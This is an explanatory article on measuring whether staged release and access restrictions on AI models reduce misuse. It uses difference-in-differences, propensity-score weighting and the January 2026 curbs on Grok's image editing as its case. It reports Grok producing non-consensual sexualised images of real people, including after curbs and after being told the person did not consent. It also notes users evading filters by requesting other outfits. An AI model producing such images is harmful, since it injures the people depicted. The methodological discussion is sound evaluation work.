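# Measuring whether staged release of AI models reduces misuse: propensity-score weighting, staggered adoption and concurrent changes

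## Staged release and the problem of judging its effect

Staged release means giving an AI model first to a few users, or in a limited form, and later to more users or in a fuller form. The term comes from 2019, when the AI company OpenAI published its text-writing model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February to 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

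Anyone could download GPT-2 once it was out. Developers now run most of their strongest models on their own servers, so what they stage is mainly who may send requests and which requests the system will answer. Any limit of either kind is a restriction, and a user who is still waiting for access is as restricted as one whom the developer has cut off. The usual forms are:

- Access for vetted partners only. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, launched in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to twelve launch partners (itself among them) and more than 40 other organisations. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is looser. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places it midway between public and closed, with identity checks and thousands of verified individual users.
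- Blocked topics. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. A looser filter in August cut those hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).
- Payment walls, which limit a model or one of its features to paying customers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats paid access as one kind of gate among several.
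- Country blocks. Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to companies with majority owners in such places, wherever the companies operate, as Mosk (2026) recounts in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*
- Full withdrawal, as when Anthropic disabled two models for every customer on 12 June 2026, an episode that the company described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

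Developers mix these approaches freely. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5 with its filters, it also offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a sister model with some of the safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### The case for staging, and the doubts

One argument for staged release is that nobody knows in advance what people will do with a new model, and a narrow release lets the developer find out while few people have it. Solaiman and colleagues used the months between GPT-2 releases to study risks with four outside research groups, and hoped that the public would meanwhile grow a little more suspicious of what it read. Some releases are also irreversible. A developer can close an account on its own servers but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. *Video Deepfake Abuse*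 (2025) therefore argues for watching real users, and patching what goes wrong, before releasing a model's weights (its parameters). In software security, defenders are racing attackers, and Anthropic presented Glasswing as a head start for the defenders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out a general rule under which access narrows as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow.

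The oldest doubt about staged release is that people who want to misuse a model can get one elsewhere. Students rebuilt GPT-2 during the nine months of its staged release, and one group published its copy. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that holding back the last version would not stop a motivated imitator. Solaiman also records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its maker opened a hosted version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes staged deployment as little more than an initial filter against foreseeable harms, since users who can retrain a model can cheaply remove its safeguards. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and argues that, once capabilities have spread across the field, limits on any single deployment do little to reduce overall misuse.

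Staged release also has drawbacks for everyone else. Even after the August change, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI at first limited GPT‑5.6 Sol to trusted partners at the US government's request, but its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, objects that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Solaiman worries about power concentrating in the few organisations that decide who gets access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a related concern that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics.

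It is hard to judge whether a restriction works despite leaks and substitutes, or whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, without some estimate of how much misuse it prevents. Developers have mostly made these decisions without one. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, criticised the way companies decide on access as ad hoc, opaque and short of empirical support. They wrote that decision-makers are very uncertain how much risk they add by giving a particular kind of access to a particular audience.

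### Why a fall in misuse proves little

OpenAI staff monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2. They found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and there was less discussion by the second release, in May 2019. The decline may not be due to staging, since Solaiman and colleagues thought press attention after the February announcement had prompted the discussion. They also warned that highly skilled groups, such as those working for states, are hard to observe. The record is equally consistent with a restriction that prevented a great deal of misuse and one that prevented none because text generators in 2019 were not much use to fraudsters.

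What the record lacks is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the restricted units without the restriction. (A unit is whatever the analyst compares, such as a country, an account, a forum or a software project.) Write Y¹ for a unit's misuse under the restriction and Y⁰ for its misuse without it. The quantity of interest is then the effect on the restricted, which statisticians abbreviate ATT, for "average treatment effect on the treated":

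ATT = average of (Y¹ − Y⁰) over the restricted units

Nobody observes Y⁰ for a unit while it is under restriction, so every estimate depends on a substitute, and the two obvious substitutes are both poor.

The first is the unit's own past. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the level of deepfake risk before and after 22 policies. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. It rose by 0.29 after the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, which was too little to pass the paper's significance test. Crediting TikTok's rules with the fall takes the same reasoning as blaming the Act for the rise, which hardly anyone would do. A pandemic and a US election campaign were also under way in August 2020. A concurrent change is anything else that alters misuse at about the time of a restriction. With AI models there are many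 candidates, such as a rival's new release or a police operation.

The other stand-in is a group of units that the restriction did not affect. The problem with this comparison is confounding, where some factor affects both which units face the restriction and how their misuse develops. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating US state policies, gives the example of states with high overdose rates, which may be more likely to pass laws to reduce overdoses. Comparing those states with the rest can make a useful law look harmful. AI developers also choose their partners deliberately. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes later partners as organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Mosk found that even before the project began, attackers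 exploited 1.8% of the flaws in the chosen firms' products within two months of disclosure, compared with 0.9% of other flaws. An analyst who looked only at the period after the launch could have mistaken that existing gap for an effect of the programme.

### Subtracting one change from another

Difference-in-differences combines the two stand-ins. The analyst subtracts the change in the comparison units from the change in the restricted units over the same period. *Quasi-experimental methods for pharmacoepidemiology* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2024) traces the idea to John Snow's investigation of London's 1854 cholera outbreak. Health researchers now routinely use it to study laws and programmes that they cannot assign at random.

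In an invented example, a developer blocks a model in one group of countries and keeps it available in another. Police in both groups record the number of phishing reports per 100,000 people each month.

| | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the block | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Countries without it | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Difference | 20 | 5 | −15 |

Phishing reports in the blocked countries fell from 80 to 50, so a before-and-after comparison suggests that the block prevented 30 reports. If we compare the blocked countries with the others only after the block, it seems to have caused 5 reports, because the blocked countries still had 5 more. Difference-in-differences assumes that without the block, reports in the blocked countries would have fallen by 15, as they did in the other countries. That would have left 65 reports instead of 50, so the method estimates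 that the block prevented 15.

That figure of 65 depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed equally without the restriction. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) relied on the same assumption to study an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org gave to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Petitions had followed similar trends in all four countries beforehand, so the study attributed the later divergence to the tool. Similar earlier trends make the assumption easier to believe, but Stone and colleagues call it "inherently untestable", because no one can observe how the restricted units would have changed without the restriction.

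Whether two groups change "equally" also depends on whether the change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The comparison countries lost 15 reports, a quarter of their total. If the blocked countries would also have lost a quarter without the block, they would have fallen to 60, and the block prevented 10 reports instead of 15. Kennedy-Shaffer points out that trends can be parallel on only one such scale, so the analyst has to pick one and defend it. Mosk compares Glasswing firms with Chinese firms that disclose far fewer flaws, and assumes that the proportional difference between them would have stayed constant.

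We can use algebra to show what the subtraction removes. In the notation of Wang, Hamad and White (2024), in *Advances in Difference-in-differences Methods for Policy Evaluation Research*, κ is the comparison group's starting level, α is the fixed gap between the groups, β is the change common to both, and δ is the effect of the restriction.

- Comparison group: κ before, κ + β after, a change of β.
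- Restricted group: κ + α before, κ + α + β + δ after, a change of β + δ.

Calculating each group's change over time removes κ and α, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes β, which leaves δ. In the phishing example, κ is 60, α is 20, and β and δ are both −15. The gap α includes every difference between the groups that stays constant during the study, measured or not, such as language or a long-standing habit of reporting crime. The common change β includes shocks that affect both groups equally, such as a better spam filter that reaches every mailbox in the same month.

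The subtraction does not remove a shock that affects only one group. If police in the blocked countries broke up a phishing ring in the month of the block, and this alone prevented 10 reports, the subtraction would still yield −15, but only −5 of that would be due to the block. The numbers in the table would be the same as before, so no calculation from them could reveal the mistake.

Mosk faced this problem in practice. China regulates the disclosure of software flaws, and if it had tightened its rules around April 2026, Chinese firms would have disclosed less and the Glasswing firms would have appeared to gain more from the model than they did. Mosk could predict how tighter rules would show up in the data, and looked for those signs. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and the share that came out through independent channels did not change. Both findings count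 against a tightening of the rules.

### Adding the propensity score

Parallel trends is often easier to accept between similar units than between whole groups. If phishing grows faster in countries where many people are new to the internet, and the developer mostly blocks those countries, phishing trends in the two groups would diverge even without the block. The propensity score is the probability that a unit is restricted, given its characteristics before the restriction. Analysts use it to weight the comparison units so that, as a group, they resemble the restricted units on those characteristics.

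Epidemiologists combine this weighting with differencing because the two methods deal with different sources of error. Weighting can correct for measured characteristics, such as the share of new internet users, that cause outcomes in the groups to follow different trends. Differencing removes fixed differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones. An unmeasured factor that changes differently over time in the two groups can still bias the estimate.

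Developers and governments are restricting AI models on different dates and for different users, while rival models, safeguards and policing are also changing. Could researchers estimate how much misuse such a restriction prevents by comparing units restricted at different times, weighted so that their characteristics before the restriction match?

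## Choosing the restriction, the units and the measure of misuse

Before estimating the effect, an analyst has to decide what the restriction is, which units to compare and what to count as misuse. These choices can reverse the sign of the result. The limits on Grok's image tools in January 2026 are a good test case because several came within a week, and journalists, campaigners and academics all published measurements of the misuse.

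Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and anyone who sees a photograph there can tag the account, ask for a change and get the altered picture as a public reply. On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images the account posted. The count, which covered images of all kinds, rose from 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

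### What exactly is the restriction?

X and three governments responded with four kinds of restriction. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the 14 January statement in which X announced two of them.

| Restriction | Start | What it stopped | Who kept access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment wall | 9 January | Image requests to Grok on X from users who do not pay | Paying users |
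| Block on revealing edits | 14 January | Edits by Grok's X account that put real people in bikinis or similar clothing | Nobody using that account |
| Legal geoblocks | Announced 14 January | Any image of a real person in a bikini, underwear or the like from Grok on X, in places where such images are illegal | Users in other places |
| National blocks | Indonesia 10 January, Malaysia 11 January, the Philippines later in January | All use of Grok | Users in other countries |

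Studying each restriction answers a different policy question. The payment wall tests whether a fee and a credit card on file deter abusers. The block on revealing edits tests a filter, and the national blocks test the removal of a whole product, including its harmless uses. An analyst who treats everything between 9 and 14 January as one restriction can estimate the combined effect but not the effect of each part. Methods exist for separating the effects of bundled measures if the measures start on different dates or reach different people.

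The start date of the restriction also needs checking. Conger and colleagues date the payment wall to 8 January, while Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, dates it to 9 January, a difference that time zones may explain. When an account is posting half a million images a day, a one-day error assigns many images to the wrong period.

A restriction may also be announced before it takes effect in practice. Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that on the afternoon after X's statement, free users could still alter pictures through an edit button. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X had announced its curbs and still obtained sexualised images, even after warning that the person in the photograph did not consent.

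The analyst therefore has to choose between studying the restriction as X announced it and as it worked in practice. Ben-Michael, Feller and Stuart (2020), in *A trial emulation approach for policy evaluations with group-level longitudinal data*, faced the same choice with American stay-at-home orders, which many people anticipated or ignored. They estimated the effect of the order itself, however well people followed it. Clinical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, because it counts patients in their assigned group whether or not they took the drug. For Grok, it would measure the effect of X's announced restriction, gaps included. A small effect would be evidence against X's filter, but not against filters in general.

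### Which units leave anything to compare with?

Difference-in-differences needs units that the restriction did not reach. X imposed its paywall worldwide, so comparing countries cannot measure its effect. Stone and colleagues describe the same problem in American health policy, where a federal law that starts in every state at once leaves no state for comparison.

Accounts are more promising units, because free accounts lost the tool on 9 January while paying accounts kept it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. This shows that the paywall kept most free users out, but not how much misuse fell. If verified users had carried on as before and no free user had subscribed, Grok's account would have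 posted 78% fewer images. The fall in abusive images could have been larger or smaller, depending on which group's images were more often abusive. Ashley St Clair, one of the women whose pictures users altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

A comparison of free and paying accounts has three complications:

- Free users could join the paying group for about $8 a month. People who subscribed on 10 January because they wanted to go on undressing strangers would then count as unrestricted, and their misuse would make the wall look more effective than it was. The analyst has to fix each account's group by its status before the wall.
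- The wall was meant to bring free accounts' use of Grok for images to zero, so counting only images from Grok would merely confirm that it worked. The count has to include abusive images that those accounts made with other tools.
- A few accounts may dominate the averages. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, traced 1,526 abusive requests on X to 839 users, and just nine of those users made a fifth of the requests.

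Countries are useful units for studying the national blocks. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) dates the end of Indonesia's block to 1 February, after three weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had already reported on 26 January that access was back in all three countries, so Indonesia's status in the last week of January is uncertain. For nearly all of this time, X's own worldwide limits also applied in countries without a block. Comparing countries with and without a block would therefore measure the misuse a block prevented beyond those limits, which is probably much less than it would have prevented in the first days of January.

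Misuse is also hard to assign to a country. The person who asks for an image, the person in it and the people who see it may live in three different countries. Indonesia's block stopped people there from using Grok, but someone in Brazil could still use it to alter an Indonesian woman's photograph. The block will therefore look weaker if the analyst counts victims by country instead of requests.

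The legal geoblocks also vary by country, but an analyst would need a dated list from X of the places where they apply. That list can change whenever a legislature acts. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European Union's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. The ban may have moved some countries from unrestricted to restricted.

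Comparing products is harder still. X's January limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, but these are a poor comparison because people who lost the tool on X could switch to them. Rival chatbots are also a poor comparison. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the requests that Reuters tried on Grok, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*, and a product with almost no misuse to begin with can't be used to estimate how misuse on Grok would have changed without the limits.

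When a restriction reaches everybody, an analyst can sometimes compare kinds of content instead of kinds of user. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did this for two events in spring 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which outlaws publishing intimate images without consent, and a week later the deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed. The study compared sections for sexual deepfakes on three other forums with sections for other pornography on the same site. For each deepfake section, it built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the other sections that had followed the same path before the vote.

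The same approach would suit X's block on revealing edits. Paying users could still ask Grok to change a background or add a hat, so those edits could be used to estimate how revealing edits would have changed without the block. The comparison would fail if users who were refused switched to requests that the analyst had classed as harmless. Conger and colleagues found some sign of this. By 22 January, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

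### Counts, shares and harm

At least six groups measured sexualised images from Grok's X account. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the report that preceded the AI Forensics briefing, contains one estimate. Conger and colleagues made their own estimate and reported another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Nolan reported one by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher.

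| Who measured | When | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 images | People in sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
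| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images the account posted | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images the account posted | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The top four rows describe the same account at almost the same time, yet they range from 41% to 85%. Much of that spread must come from definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the Center also counted men, children and images of people in swimwear. The counts vary even more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the Center's figures imply 190 sexualised images a minute. The detection company Copyleaks found about one a minute on 31 December in the images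 it observed, which Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* calls a conservative estimate. Estimates of the total number of images, sexualised or not, also differ. Oh's figures imply about 7,900 an hour, while the count by Conger and colleagues averages about 20,000 an hour over nine days.

In the last column, only the 53% and the under 10% use the same definition, so the 3% is not evidence of a further fall in misuse. The first two figures count images of people in minimal attire, which include a picture of an invented woman in a bikini, or of a user who asked for one of herself. The 3% comes from Fontana and colleagues, who counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. An AI model first flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer kept 1,526. In 57 of those, the users presented themselves as the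 person in the picture, and leaving them out lowers the estimate from 3.05% to 2.94%. The researchers have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and they state that they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed level.

The fall to under 10% is better evidence, but its timing leaves the cause unclear. AI Forensics observed it on 13 and 14 January, and X announced its block on revealing edits on the 14th. X may have switched on the filter before announcing it, or the payment wall may have removed the users who made most of the sexualised images. Verified users made 22% of the images. If only 10% of theirs had shown minimal attire all along, free users would have needed a rate of 65% to bring the overall figure to 53% (0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 65 ≈ 53). A gap that large between two groups using the same tool during the same craze seems unlikely, so the better guess is that X switched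 on the filter early.

A share also doesn't show changes in volume. If a restriction halves both the abusive images and the harmless ones, the abusive share stays the same. This matters for Grok because the paywall cut off harmless requests too. Bouchaud estimates that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected later, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image from Grok. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is for requests and the second is for finished images, but they suggest that people were using Grok much less for images. An analyst should report the number of abusive images per day, with the share beside it.

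Neither number measures harm to victims. An image that thousands of people see probably does more damage than one that nobody opens, and 50 images of one classmate do a different kind of harm from one image each of 50 film stars. Old images also keep doing harm after a restriction stops new ones, and Bouchaud found most of the December material still online. Better measures would be the number of people targeted, the number of views, or victims' reports to hotlines and police, though victims may stop filing reports if nothing happens. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks.

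### Starting the clock at the peak

Companies and governments tend to restrict a product when its misuse is at its worst. Misuse is then likely to fall even if the restriction has no effect, because units chosen for an extreme value usually have a less extreme one next time (regression to the mean). Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, warns of this in programmes that enrol high-risk patients and then take credit for their improvement. *Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* similarly notes that a road with many accidents in one period will probably have fewer in the next, because accident numbers fluctuate.

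If counts vary around a stable average μ, the expected next value after a value x is

μ + ρ(x − μ)

where ρ is the correlation between one period's count and the next. Take an invented set of forums that average 100 abusive posts a month, with ρ = 0.5. A regulator restricts a forum that has just reached 160. Without any restriction, the expected count for the following month is 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 130. A before-and-after comparison would credit the regulator with preventing 30 posts. Difference-in-differences would make the same mistake, because forums near the average would stay at about 100 and there would be nothing to subtract.

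A new feature and a post by Musk set off the surge on Grok, so it was more than random fluctuation. But crazes also fade, which biases the estimate in the same direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the problem more generally, noting that the parallel trends assumption fails if governors issue stay-at-home orders in response to rising case counts.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a restriction appears to have succeeded or failed. Suppose that Grok's account posted 100,000 images a day in the week after the payment wall (an invented figure). That would be 80% below the 490,000 a day of early January, but almost three times the 35,000 a day of late December. Neither baseline is right, because the December one mostly predates the editing feature and the January one is the peak of a craze. It is better to find comparison units that went through the same craze. Paying accounts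 did, which is another reason to prefer them to other countries or products.

### One model's misuse and total misuse

A developer may want to know how much its own product contributes to abuse, while a legislator usually wants to know how much abuse there is altogether. The closure of MrDeepfakes shows how much the answers can differ. A count of posts on that site would have fallen to zero. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts elsewhere and found more than their synthetic controls predicted: 737 more a week in one forum's deepfake section, 103 more under another's "AI-generated" tag and 3,294 more on a board for adult requests on the anonymous forum 4chan. The rise on the first forum began in mid-March, weeks before the vote, so the two events may not explain all of it.

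For a time, Grok's misuse came close to the total for public abuse. Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok, against an average of 79 an hour on five other leading deepfake sites. If 79 is the average for each site, the five together made 395 an hour. Had X's limits halved Grok's output, the other sites would have needed to increase theirs more than ninefold to offset the reduction. That calculation covers public images only. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, notes that the trade in such images on X goes well beyond Grok, and nobody outside xAI can count what people make privately in Grok's app.

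### When the restriction changes what gets counted

Analysts observe only the misuse that somebody detects. If M is the true number of incidents and d is the proportion detected, the recorded number is d × M, and a restriction can change both M and d.

In an invented example, a developer's monitoring catches 80% of 1,000 incidents a month, so it records 800. The developer then blocks a group of users. Most of them switch to a tool that nobody monitors, so incidents fall only to 900 a month. Researchers and police together detect 30% of those, or 270. Recorded incidents therefore fall by 66%, while actual misuse falls by 10%.

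Developers' own logs are the extreme case, because they record nothing about users without access, whether those users have given up or moved to another model. Logs can show whether a block works and what users did before it, but they cannot measure the outcome for restricted users afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues had an equivalent concern about COVID-19, where a change in a state's testing could look like an effect on cases.

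Detection can also change when people change their wording. Bouchaud found "bikini" among the most common terms in December's requests. In February and March, after X had been blocking revealing edits for weeks, only 5% of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues found involved swapping clothes for swimwear. Over half asked for another sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. A researcher who tracked the word "bikini" would have missed most of the remaining abuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro faced a similar problem on a site where users choose their own tags. Posts tagged "Celebrities" were below the synthetic control after the vote, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers could not rule out that users had merely begun to avoid the tag.

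Deleted images are another gap. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 of their 51,477 image conversations, perhaps because users or X had removed them. The true abusive share was about 3% if none of the missing pictures was abusive, and 5.8% if all of them were. The more abusive images X removes before researchers collect their data, the more they will undercount those Grok made.

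The error can also go the other way. A ban attracts publicity and victims learn where to complain, so reports can rise even as abuse falls. The best protection is a measurement that does not depend on who has access and uses the same sampling and definition before and after the restriction. This is difficult for outsiders to do on X. Fontana and colleagues requested data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and when X refused, they collected public posts through ten accounts of their own.

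### The trial one would have run

Epidemiologists make these decisions explicit by describing the randomised trial that would answer their question, known as the target trial, and then imitating it as closely as their data allow. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, stress that a unit should become eligible, enter its group and begin follow-up at the same moment, as it would in a real trial. They cite a review of 200 observational studies of drugs, in which more than three-quarters had at least one avoidable bias because these moments did not coincide. Sorting X's users by whether they had subscribed by the end of January would be this kind of mistake, because it uses later behaviour to decide who was restricted at the start.

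For the payment wall, the ideal trial would have had X draw lots to decide which accounts lost the image tool. A study of what actually happened has to use paid status instead, and so depends on free and paying accounts following parallel trends. Its specification could read:

- Eligibility: accounts outside Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines that asked Grok for an image on X between 1 and 28 December 2025. This rule does not select accounts for their behaviour at the peak.
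- Restriction: loss of Grok's image tool on X, for accounts without a paid subscription on 7 January 2026. An account stays in this group even if its owner subscribes later or finds a way round the wall.
- Comparison: accounts with a paid subscription on 7 January, which kept the tool.
- Start date: 9 January. The analyst leaves out 8 January, because reports disagree about which day the wall went up.
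- Outcome: the number of sexualised images of real people, with no sign of consent, that each account requests or posts on X per day, whatever tool made them. Researchers capture posts as they appear and apply one definition throughout.
- Follow-up: 9 to 12 January. By the 13th a filter may already have been restricting the paying accounts too, so the study could show what the wall did in its first four days and nothing about whether the effect lasted.

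## Weighting the comparison group by propensity score

Free and paying accounts on X might not follow parallel trends. People who pay for X may use it more, and heavy users may take longer to tire of a craze. Weighting can correct for these differences if the analyst can measure them.

In an invented example, a developer restricts a model in 8 of 16 regions, mostly high-crime ones. An analyst counts fraud reports per 100,000 people before and after the restriction.

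| | Restricted regions | Unrestricted regions | Change without the restriction | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime | 6 | 2 | +30 | +22 |
| Low-crime | 2 | 6 | +10 | +2 |

The true effect is −8 in every restricted region. Reports rise by an average of (6 × 22 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 17 in the restricted regions and (2 × 30 + 6 × 10) / 8 = 15 in the others, so difference-in-differences estimates the effect as 17 − 15 = +2. This makes the restriction look slightly harmful, because fraud was going to rise fastest in high-crime regions and the developer restricted most of those.

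Adding each region's crime level to the regression as a control variable leaves the estimate for the 16 regions at +2. A region's crime level before the restriction is a fixed number, so it cancels out when the regression compares changes. Sant'Anna and Zhao (2018), in *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, point out that the usual regression rules out trends that vary with a unit's characteristics, and those trends are the whole problem here. Adjusting this way is nonetheless popular. Feng, Ganguli and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice*, reviewed 42 recent papers from three leading American medical journals. Of the 34 that adjusted for characteristics, 27 put them straight into the regression, five used matching or weighting, and two used the doubly robust methods described below.

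### What belongs in the score

Weighting relies on a milder version of parallel trends, which has to hold only between units with the same characteristics X:

average change in Y⁰ among restricted units with X = average change in Y⁰ among comparison units with X

High-crime regions may follow a different path from low-crime ones, as long as restricted and unrestricted high-crime regions would have followed the same path.

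Differencing already removes constant gaps, so Feng and colleagues advise analysts to adjust for characteristics that drive trends and see no need to adjust for those that affect only levels. In the phishing example, the score should probably include the share of people who are new to the internet, and it can omit language. Including a characteristic that predicts the restriction but is unrelated to misuse, such as whether the developer has a local sales office, makes the weights more uneven, and so the estimate noisier, without removing any bias.

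The score must include only characteristics that the restriction cannot affect. If a block drives people to virtual private networks (which hide a user's location) and the analyst balances the groups on use of these networks, the weights will hide part of the block's effect. *Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system with prediction modeling*, a protocol for evaluating software that identifies emergency patients with social needs, excludes counts of emergency visits and screenings from its score for this reason. Measuring characteristics before the restriction starts usually solves the problem, unless people expected the restriction. For example, if a developer announces a block a month ahead, people may rush to use the model during that month, so the analyst should use characteristics measured before the announcement.

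### From scores to weights

Analysts usually estimate the propensity score, e, by logistic regression:

ln[e / (1 − e)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a characteristic and the regression finds the values of b that best predict which units are restricted. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the fitted scores are simply the proportions in the data. They are 6/8 = 0.75 for high-crime regions and 2/8 = 0.25 for low-crime ones.

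Each restricted unit keeps a weight of 1. Each comparison unit gets a weight equal to its odds of restriction, e / (1 − e), which is 3 for high-crime regions and 1/3 for low-crime regions. The two high-crime comparison regions now count as six and the six low-crime ones count as two, the same mix as in the restricted group. The weighted change in the comparison group is

(2 × 3 × 30 + 6 × ⅓ × 10) / (2 × 3 + 6 × ⅓) = 200 / 8 = 25

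and the estimate is 17 − 25 = −8, the true effect.

Abadie (2005), in *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, put the whole calculation into one formula. Let D be 1 for a restricted unit and 0 for a comparison unit, and let ΔY be the unit's change in misuse. Then

ATT = average over all units of [(D − e) / (1 − e)] × ΔY, divided by the proportion of units restricted

The fraction equals 1 for a restricted unit and −e / (1 − e) for a comparison unit, so the formula adds up the restricted changes and subtracts the weighted comparison changes. In the example, the sum is 8 × 17 − 200 = −64. Dividing by the 16 regions gives −4, and dividing that by one half gives −8. The formula is valid if parallel trends holds among units with the same characteristics, every kind of restricted unit has some unrestricted counterparts, and the model for e is right. When units become restricted on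 different dates, analysts can estimate an effect for each starting date and weight each comparison this way.

Weighting has a price in precision. A common measure of the remaining information is the effective number of comparison units:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 8² / (2 × 9 + 6 × 1/9) ≈ 3.4

After weighting, the eight comparison regions carry about as much information as 3.4 equally weighted ones, because two of them have three-quarters of the total weight. If a data leak in one of those two caused 20 extra fraud reports, the weighted comparison change would move by 7.5 reports, instead of 2.5 without weights.

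Before looking at outcomes, the analyst checks whether the weights have worked. The usual check is the standardised mean difference for each characteristic:

(mean in the restricted group − weighted mean in the comparison group) / standard deviation

In the example, 75% of restricted regions and 25% of comparison regions are high-crime. The standard deviation is 0.43, so the groups differ by about 1.15 standard deviations before weighting and by zero afterwards. Many analysts accept any difference below 0.1, the limit in *Medicaid Spending in Coordination-Only Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans*, a study of American health insurance. Groups with the same averages can still differ in how characteristics combine. For example, two groups of users may have the same average age and the same proportion of men, although the men are mostly young in one group and mostly old in the other.

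A good score balances the groups, which is different from predicting the restriction accurately. If a model could predict perfectly which units a developer restricts, no comparable units would be left. Some newer methods therefore build the balance check into the estimation by choosing the values of b that make the weighted averages match. *A difference-in-differences estimator by covariate balancing propensity score* (2025) adapts one such method to difference-in-differences.

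### Protection against one wrong model

The weights are only as good as the model for e. An alternative is to skip the weights and model the outcome: use the comparison units to predict how misuse changes for each kind of unit, then subtract that prediction from what happened in the restricted units. That fails if the prediction is wrong. Sant'Anna and Zhao combine the two approaches. If m(X) is the predicted change for an unrestricted unit with characteristics X, their estimate is

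average of (ΔY − m(X)) over the restricted units − weighted average of (ΔY − m(X)) over the comparison units

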